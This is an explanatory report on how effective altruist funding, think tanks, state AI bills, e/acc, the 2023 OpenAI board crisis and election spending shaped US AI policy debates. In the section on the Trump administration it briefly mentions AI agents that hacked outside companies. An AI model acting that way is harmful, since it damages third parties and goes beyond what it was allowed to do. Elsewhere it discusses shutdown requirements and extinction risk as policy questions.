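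Cruz thought RAND was serving large AI companies. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the companies' "charitable arm", when it had given money to one of them and its main donor had bought shares in another. He also wrongly described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Matheny had been one of the original five trustees, but Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. But he was still a trustee in October, when his staff were drafting rules for Anthropic and its competitors.

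President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Chips for China

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces part of this policy to CSET. Matheny, by then in the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan, a CSET scholar, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and non-profits. Semafor later called Buchanan one of the key architects of the export controls.

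The Examiner notes that Moskovitz funded CSET and owned shares in Anthropic, which later urged Trump to keep the controls. But Open Philanthropy launched CSET two years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have been trying to help the company. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy's money ultimately didn't pay for that work. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

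The policy is also in tension with the donor's stated aims. On the 2019 grant page, Open Philanthropy complained that security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and warned that pursuing it single-mindedly could lead to accidents and arms races. Three years later, a CSET scholar helped design controls meant to keep America ahead. The two positions can be reconciled, since some effective altruists think a lead gives safety researchers more time, but nobody could have predicted the controls from the grant page.

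The controls had powerful supporters outside the movement. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its best chipmaking machines. Members of both parties wanted to go further. Matheny and Buchanan probably influenced the timing and design of the new controls, but the US government would very likely have restricted chips without their involvement.

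The movement's allies have had less success since then. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a later Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. That summer the Republican senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence legislation, but Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, lobbied against it and Congress left the bill out of the final version. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China one of its more powerful chips.

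### California and New York

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in Biden's order. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued them if they broke the rules and the model caused a catastrophe.

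The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill and helped Wiener draft it, so here the network was openly asking for a law. The bill's two co-sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI's harms in general, and the Economic Security Project's California arm, which wanted the state to build public computing power so that a few companies wouldn't control the technology. Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union also supported the bill.

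OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House. They argued that it would discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to use, and that safety rules should be national. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made many of them. He dropped a new regulator from the bill and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety testing and could have gained from mandatory audits. He promised to give up his shares.

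The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford scientist who had opposed the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the future Anthropic trustee. The group recommended making companies disclose more, and Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines.

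| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York |
| Authors | Scott Wiener | Scott Wiener | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |
| Safety plan | Write and follow it | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
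| Largest fine | A share of the training cost | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Encode and the Economic Security Project's California arm also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of its own, and industry associations still objected.

New York's bill was originally much closer to SB 1047. The version that passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. After companies objected, Governor Kathy Hochul refused to sign it until the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53.

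The movement and its allies got the two states to consider regulating large AI developers, and without them these particular laws might not exist. But the states dropped the requirements that companies disliked most. A large developer can now satisfy both laws mainly by publishing a safety plan it would probably have written anyway, following it, and reporting when something goes badly wrong.

### Expertise or capture?

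Critics on the left and right distrust this network for different reasons. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that campaigns on present harms, argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Cruz complained of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to make rules for its own benefit. Strict rules can protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors, from start-ups that can't.

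The money and attention were lopsided in 2023, but it is harder to show that laws against present harms failed as a result. Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, including several on deepfakes, in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. In the first half of 2026, legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, and presumably few of them were about extinction. Congress has passed very little AI legislation on either present harms or extinction. Its failure to legislate began before Horizon, since lawmakers who had never heard of effective altruism had already failed for years before ChatGPT to pass a national privacy law.

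Cruz's charge is most plausible for licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, and Blumenthal, who had a former OpenAI employee on his staff, proposed one that September. Licensing would have been a minor burden for OpenAI but might have shut out new competitors. However, Congress never adopted it, and the state bills exempted small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta all tried to stop SB 1047, which would be surprising if the bill favoured big companies.

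Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. The company supported chip controls and SB 53, and accepted SB 1047 after Wiener amended it. Its early investors funded many of the people who worked on these policies. Anthropic could gain commercially from rules that suit a company already spending heavily on safety, but its founders and those investors believed in such rules before the company existed. Their support would therefore look much the same whether they were sincere or self-interested.

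The network's defenders reply that it supplied knowledge the government lacked, and the government did lack that knowledge. In the 1990s Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced some 750 reports in 23 years and by then cost $22 million a year. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides now come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something about AI.

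This reply justifies having experts but doesn't settle who should pay them. Kevin Kosar, of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, thinks private fellowships are broadly good but wonders why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself. A modern version of the old office might cost about $100 million a year, roughly the total that Open Philanthropy gave CSET. Until Congress provides that money, many congressional offices would rely more on company lobbyists if they refused Horizon's fellows.

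### The industry pushes back

Companies that disliked talk of AI catastrophe began to organise in 2024. A Politico story quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The campaign seems to have swayed some members of Congress. Representative Ted Lieu had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked [him] out". A year later, as co-chair of the House's AI task force, he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on the technology.

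The companies can also outspend the safety groups. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying on all subjects and Google spent $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Some of the industry's methods resemble the fellowships. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) found that a non-profit full of AI lobbyists had taken senior aides to visit companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes a similar trip to Austin, where a dozen aides met executives from companies that want Congress to override state AI laws.

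So far Congress has not given the companies what they wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Cruz had championed. Effective altruists were a small part of the coalition against the ban, which included child safety campaigners, musicians and Republican governors. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Both sides have since also turned to campaign spending.

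The White House has been harder to predict. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's advisers were close to adopting many of the Biden-era policies they had mocked. Two weeks later, Trump backed off an executive order after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, lobbied against it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order he eventually signed, on AI and cybersecurity, as largely extending checks that companies already did with the government before releasing a model.

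Most of the people the movement helped into policy still work in it, though fewer of them have power. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* found that most of Biden's leading AI advisers had gone to universities and think tanks, and a few to companies. Horizon has more than 100 fellows and alumni and was recruiting its next class in the summer of 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026). Hammond's think tank now imitates it on the right with a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for congressional and administration staff, because he thinks Republicans are especially short of people who understand the technology.

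## How did AI safety and acceleration become opposing identities?

When companies and investors began to organise against AI safety rules in 2024, they could use slogans that a few anonymous Twitter users had been trying out for two years. In May 2022 an account called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), the position that AI and other technology should advance as fast as possible. Its founders chose the name as a parody of effective altruism. By the end of 2023 a billionaire investor had taken up their cause, and commentators were explaining a crisis at OpenAI as a battle between the two movements.

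### A joke that caught on

The founders got to know each other in Twitter's audio chat rooms, where five to twenty people would talk at three or four in the morning. Two of them described those nights to Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a conversation transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023). They had bonded by making fun of effective altruists and AI safety researchers, whom they saw as hall monitors. A user called Zesty came up with the name. One of the two founders, bayeslord, said they were too busy to write long defences of their views, and that staying vague gave critics less to attack.

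A 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom also seriously worried bayeslord. Bostrom argued that if someone invented a technology that let small groups destroy civilisation, stopping them could take intensive surveillance and a much stronger world government. He stopped short of calling for either, but bayeslord read the paper as a recommendation. By early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried was spending money on politics, and bayeslord feared that rich people who shared Bostrom's ideas would soon be able to act on them.

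Many people who liked the slogan did not work on AI. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, attributes its appeal to the mood in Silicon Valley. The public had mostly admired technology companies until about 2016, then began to blame them for addiction, high rents and political strife. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement warning that their own technology might cause extinction. E/acc offered technologists a way to be proud of building things again. Andreessen took an interest, as did Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and some supporters added "e/acc" to their names online. In an informal Twitter poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right.

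The founders called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, but they did not oppose all safety work. Bayeslord described alignment research as valuable "reliability engineering" and wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then co-founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up. Fortune (2023) reported that later that month he defended billionaires on a podcast by comparing their wealth to proof-of-stake, a system in which people who put up more of a cryptocurrency have more say in running its ledger.

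### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and bayeslord had set out their philosophy in July 2022. Writing as beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon starts from physics and reasons roughly as follows:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and use up more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
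2. Living things are especially good at this because they copy themselves. Intelligent ones are better still because they can find new sources of energy.
3. Companies and countries are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism is a form of intelligence, since it moves resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow.
4. The universe therefore favours bigger and cleverer civilisations. People should follow its "will" by speeding up AI, even if intelligence has to leave human bodies behind to reach the stars.

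The first step draws on a real result about entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. The physicist Gavin Crooks showed that

probability of a process ÷ probability of the same process in reverse = e^S

where S is the entropy the process produces, in suitable units. If S is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. For a breaking egg S is astronomically larger, which is why nobody sees one reassemble itself. But the formula compares a process with its own reverse. It does not compare two different futures, so it can't show that a civilisation that burns more energy is likelier than one that burns less. England's extension of the idea to the origin of life is still speculative.

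The last step is weaker, because a tendency in nature is not a reason to help it along. A commenter on the post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. And if physics did favour acceleration exponentially, acceleration would need little help from a movement on Twitter.

Verdon has a better argument about competition. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the companies in an industry grow by 10% a year and the other half, equal in size at first, don't grow at all. Average growth, weighted by size, is 5% in the first year and 5.2% in the second, because the growing half now makes up more of the industry. If instead half grow by 20% and half shrink by 10%, the average also starts at 5% but reaches 7.1% in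 the second year. Regulators who make every company behave alike remove the differences that selection works on. They also have to predict how a complicated economy will respond to their rules, which Verdon thinks is practically impossible.

This is a good reason to let many companies try many things, as long as a company's failure hurts mainly that company. Selection can't work after a failure that kills everybody, because it needs survivors. Verdon conceded to Andreessen that more variation brings "more potential for downside", but thought the potential gains were worth it.

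### Andreessen's list of enemies

Andreessen told the founders that he was an "un-ironic accelerationist", and on October 16, 2023 he published his own statement of accelerationist beliefs. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. It concludes that only technology can keep growth going, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited.

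Andreessen also offers a rival account of how to do good. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value of their innovations and the other 98% goes to everyone else. Andreessen concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". By this reasoning, a founder who pledges nothing to charity has already given others $49 of value for every dollar kept. An effective altruist would object that someone else might have built the same product a year later, in which case the founder has contributed only one year of it. Nordhaus's estimate is also an average for past innovations, so it is weak evidence about a technology whose worst possible accident has never happened.

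Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder". Part of this argument resembles Peter Singer's view that failing to prevent a death can be as bad as causing one. But Andreessen's conclusion follows only if faster AI saves more people than it kills, and he does not try to estimate either number.

In a section of the manifesto headed "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, and lists "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "social responsibility" among the names under which people have spread them. He also lists central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it is used. The list does not name effective altruism, but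 it includes the concerns of both AI safety and AI ethics researchers, two groups that mostly work apart and often resent each other.

At the end of his manifesto, Andreessen lists the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, starting with Beff Jezos and bayeslord. The list also includes Adam Smith, Friedrich Nietzsche, the fictional industrialist John Galt and Nick Land, the British philosopher behind modern accelerationism. Land expected capitalism and AI to leave humanity behind. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but insists that the machine works for humans.

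Andreessen's manifesto also lists as a patron saint Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian poet who glorified speed and violence and later supported Mussolini. This gives some support to Mike Brock, a former technology executive who calls the manifesto fascism in digital clothing in an essay on Techdirt. However, the sentences Brock quotes to prove that Andreessen rejects democratic oversight do not appear in the manifesto. In it, Andreessen calls for strong liberal democracies and says that markets are compatible with social welfare. A simpler explanation is that Andreessen wants fewer rules for the AI companies his firm invests in. The firm later fought California's SB 1047.

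### Five days at OpenAI

A month after the manifesto came out, on November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They also removed its president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned. OpenAI was still under the control of a non-profit whose directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. These were the four:

| Director | Background | Ties to effective altruism | What happened afterwards |
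|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Georgetown think tank CSET | Had worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET | Lost her seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had been a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain | Lost her seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | None known | Left the board, and the company in 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of the website Quora | Had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz | Stayed on the board |

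The directors' only public reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid" with them, and they offered no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave. Sutskever changed sides and signed it. Altman returned as chief executive after five days.

The board explained so little that people supplied their own explanations. Two of the four directors had links to effective altruism, and a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried two weeks earlier. Many commentators concluded that people frightened of AI had tried to stop a man who wanted to build it quickly, and had nearly destroyed a company worth tens of billions of dollars. The software engineer and writer Molly White complained in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the affair had led people to treat the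 whole debate about AI as a contest between effective altruists and effective accelerationists.

### Was it a fight between two creeds?

Later evidence points mainly to a breakdown of trust. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for two of the five days and is worried about AI, said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the decision was not caused by concerns about safety or the pace of development. It thought Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

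Two months later Toner gave her side on a podcast. According to Fortune (2024), she said she had co-published a paper in October 2023 that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman was furious, and she said he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. The directors were already talking seriously about firing him.

More details of Altman's firing emerged in sworn testimony in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission went to trial. Toner testified that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, CBS News reported. She said the decision began with Sutskever, who had come to her with his own concerns, according to Global News. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing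 Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from collapsing.

Another former director described a "toxic culture of lying", DW reported. Asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding whether the board had been right.

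Toner and McCauley have an interest in justifying what they did, and Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest. Sutskever's memo is better evidence because he wrote it for the people who then voted to dismiss Altman. He also started the effort to remove Altman, and he was neither an effective altruist nor an outsider who disliked OpenAI's technology.

The view that the dispute was between two creeds is partly right, because some of the complaints about honesty concerned safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a deposition by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. A director who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason than most to worry about a chief executive who misreports such things. But a director with no opinion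 about extinction could also have voted to remove Altman, and D'Angelo may have been one.

The 700 employees don't seem to have shared a rival ideology either. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale would have fallen through if the company had collapsed. Some liked Altman, and the board had given employees no reason to prefer its judgement to his.

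The simpler story still let critics of effective altruism cite OpenAI alongside FTX, and e/acc had gone from a Twitter joke to something that American cabinet members warned against in speeches.

### Where the two camps disagree

Neither camp has an official programme, so this table gives typical positions:

| | AI safety, as effective altruists usually argue for it | Effective accelerationism |
|---|---|---|
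| How large is the risk? | Large enough to be a global priority, with estimates often between 1% and 10% or higher | Negligible, or something that competition between many AIs will handle |
| What does delay cost? | Benefits that come later, which is bad but recoverable | Lives that AI would have saved, and decades of stagnation |
| Who should decide? | Developers, with outside testers and governments able to stop them | Whoever builds and buys the technology |
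| What should the state do? | Test the most powerful models and restrict dangerous ones | Mostly stay out of the way |

A rough calculation shows how the first two rows are connected. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that 30 million more people would die if it arrived a year later. About 8 billion people are alive, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 30 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.4 of a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore support the delay if they believe an extra year of research would remove more than about a twenty-fifth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe.

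That calculation leaves out future generations, who longtermists think matter most. In "Astronomical Waste", the 2003 essay that influenced Holden Karnofsky, Bostrom accepted that every year of delay wastes an enormous amount of possible happiness, but he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Verdon also cares about the distant future, but he thinks the threat to it is stagnation.

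The dispute over who should decide is partly about which danger is worse. Verdon and bayeslord fear that a few companies or officials will control everyone's access to intelligence, so they would rather spread AI as widely as possible. Reason's *Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?* (2024) asks Verdon about a right to AI modelled on the American right to bear arms. People in AI safety reply that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its code is on a million computers. Many of them also fear concentrated power, and a government strong enough to stop a reckless developer could abuse the same powers, so this is the hardest of the four disagreements for them.

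### What they have in common

Both camps expect AI to transform the world, probably soon, and both reason about civilisations spread across the galaxy. Someone who thinks chatbots are little more than autocomplete would find both equally strange. Verdon writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not be human or even alive. Greaves and MacAskill included digital minds in their main estimate of how many people the future may hold. An effective altruist is more likely than an accelerationist to ask whether those minds will be happy and who will control them.

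Effective altruists also favour accelerating most technology. Patrick Collison, a partner in Coefficient Giving's fund for growth and scientific progress, helped start the "progress studies" movement, which shares e/acc's complaint that innovation has slowed.

The social circles overlap too. Ray Kurzweil, one of Andreessen's patron saints, started the Singularity Summit with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel. Y Combinator, which Tan runs and Altman used to run, once accepted 80,000 Hours. In the 2023 conversation with Andreessen, Verdon praised Musk for wanting to accelerate civilisation to the stars. Within weeks, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause.

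White argues that the two philosophies have a deeper resemblance, since both let adherents justify almost anything and suit people who are getting very rich. She says both also treat superhuman AI as inevitable, which distracts from low-paid data workers, biased software and artists whose work companies use without permission. Her point about motives fits Andreessen and Bankman-Fried better than a researcher who took a pay cut to work on alignment.

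### Technology for defence

Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, tried to combine the two positions ten days after Altman's dismissal. In his essay "My techno-optimism", he agreed with Andreessen that technology had made life far better and that delaying it usually leads to more deaths. But he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at around 10%, and thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed.

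Vitalik Buterin proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for defensive. He argued that society should speed up inventions that make it easier to protect people rather than attack them, such as vaccines, better indoor air filters, secure software and tools that help readers judge whether a claim online is true. He also argued that governments have less excuse to watch everyone if people can protect themselves. He noted that Switzerland stayed free partly because its mountains are easy to defend.

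D/acc addresses bayeslord's fear of surveillance better than most AI safety proposals do. It works less well for AI itself, because a model that finds a flaw in a program can help people fix or exploit it. Buterin seems to have recognised this, and in January 2025 he suggested making AI's users, developers and owners liable for harm. If liability was not enough, he suggested creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency.

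AI ethics researchers reject the choice between the two camps because they think the urgent questions are about who is using AI on whom today. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues instead that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should prepare to cope with many kinds of accident rather than try to prevent one imagined catastrophe.

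### The TESCREAL thesis

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that safety and acceleration are two branches of one ideology. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were optimistic Californian transhumanists of the 1990s, singularitarians expect AI to surpass humans abruptly, and cosmists want to spread intelligence through space. Torres regards e/acc as a recent variant of the bundle.

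Gebru and Torres begin their argument with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, a biologist who became president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. Later transhumanists hoped to create superior beings through technology instead of selective breeding. According to Gebru and Torres, the people who now want to build AGI inherited this ambition, along with a tendency to rank people by intelligence. In their view, these people are pursuing a utopia that nobody else asked for, while others bear the harm. Gebru and Torres also object on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. They would rather build tools for well-defined tasks.

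Gebru and Torres's claim about shared people and ideas is well supported. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, Yudkowsky wrote on the extropians' email list, and both then shaped longtermism and the rationalist community. The link to eugenics is a weaker objection. Fisher, whose theorem Verdon relies on, was a committed eugenicist, but medical researchers use his statistical methods every day without sharing his views. Gebru and Torres would need to show that eugenic assumptions still affect AI companies' decisions, and the desire for profit alone explains most of those decisions.

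The acronym is also too broad. Singer's argument for famine relief does not draw on Huxley, and many people who give to malaria charities have no opinion about posthumans. Because the term covers both Verdon and the people he calls decels, legislators can't use it to predict which side someone will take on an AI law, which is usually what they want to know. It is useful instead for explaining why both sides assume that somebody will build AGI.

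### Who counts as an effective altruist?

E/acc's supporters chose that name for themselves, while "decel" and "doomer" are labels for other people. "Effective altruist" began as a name people chose for themselves but has been turning into a label for others. The movement's early members had worried that AI would give it a bad name. The Techdirt article on effective altruism quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter of AI risk charities, who wrote in 2015 that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". After FTX collapsed, people who worked on AI had reason to worry that effective altruism would damage the reputation of AI safety.

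Anthropic's founders are the best-known example of people distancing themselves from the effective altruist label. Dario Amodei said on a New York Times podcast in 2023 that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she didn't identify with the terminology and thought it seemed a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape Claude's character, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

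Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, finds these denials ridiculous. He cites a New York Times investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement to 2008. He also cites a 2010 guest post for GiveWell in which Amodei considered whether $10,000 would do more good treating adults with tuberculosis or vaccinating children, and suggested that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's. Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky wrote on their wedding website in 2017 that they were excited about effective altruism.

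The Amodeis used to think like effective altruists by any ordinary definition, and Daniela's denial is about the word more than the ideas. But the label also suggests loyalty to a movement, many of whose members think Anthropic should not be racing to build AGI at all. Someone can reasonably keep effective altruism's way of calculating how to do the most good without identifying with the movement.

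The movement's opponents don't accept that distinction. A July essay in Pirate Wires (2026) argued that many effective altruists had dropped the name after FTX but kept the ideas, and that Anthropic "was founded on EA principles". *The $43 Billion Machine*, from the conservative campaign group Bull Moose Project, applies the label even more widely. The network it describes includes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Netflix's Reed Hastings and the Tides Foundation, a progressive funder about three decades older than effective altruism. Of the money it counts, $5.9 billion has been paid out and $37.8 billion is only pledged. Coefficient Giving accounts for $3.9 billion of the money paid out, which is close to its total giving for all causes, including malaria.

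In September 2026 the Trump administration cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, September 17, 2026). Several AI agents had recently hacked outside companies, and Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called for slower development. President Trump dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax. The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups linked to effective altruism.

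A week later Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that they had obtained a memo circulating in the White House. The memo was by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser named the Amodeis among the people who built the movement's network and accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists do work on the welfare of farmed shrimp.) The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without connecting these directly to Dario Amodei. Effective altruism has critics among Democrats too. One Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

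The label serves this purpose by making a worry about technology sound like the creed of a small, unusual group. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of the movement's members leaned left, 69% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. The administration's position also doesn't quite match e/acc, though Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls it an "accelerationist AI doctrine". Verdon and bayeslord wanted to keep AI out of the hands of powerful governments, while the Pentagon wants to use it for American dominance.

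The effective altruist label now poorly describes the people who worry about AI. Few American adults had heard of effective altruism as recently as 2022, yet in a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. By then Altman, whose 2023 dismissal many people had blamed on the movement, was also asking for a slowdown.

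## How did the dispute become a contest of election money?

In 2022, four years before rival AI donors fought over seats in Congress, an effective altruist named Carrick Flynn ran for one in a new Oregon district and lost. He had studied AI policy at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford and at the think tank CSET. Few voters in the district had heard of him, and Sam Bankman-Fried paid for most of the advertising.

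### The Oregon primary

Bankman-Fried used Protect Our Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It spent $11.4 million on Flynn in the Democratic primary. No committee had ever spent so much on one candidate in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022). Protect Our Future also paid for $846,000 of support from Justice Unites Us, a committee set up to help Asian Americans in politics, although Flynn is white. Because of reporting deadlines, voters couldn't find out who had supplied the money until after the primary.

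The committee's spokesman told Michigan Public (2022) that it wanted to prevent a repeat of the government's failures in the pandemic. Backing Flynn was a typical hits-based bet, with a small chance of a large payoff. According to *Some potential lessons from Carrick's congressional bid*, an essay on the EA Forum, Flynn would have had an outside chance of getting President Biden's pandemic prevention plan through Congress.

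Flynn came second of nine, with about half as many votes as Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Outside groups had spent about $14 million to support him, or more than $1,000 for each vote he got. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) attributed much of the loss to Flynn himself, who never tried to meet the mayor of the district's largest city and alienated environmentalists. The money also hurt him because its source dominated the headlines, as OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022) notes.

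Most of the movement's own post-mortems focused on how to win next time, but *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* argued that effective altruists would do no good or some harm in elected office, and should try to influence politicians already in office. Donors worried about AI later came closer to this approach by backing candidates who had already passed laws.

### Fairshake and its imitator

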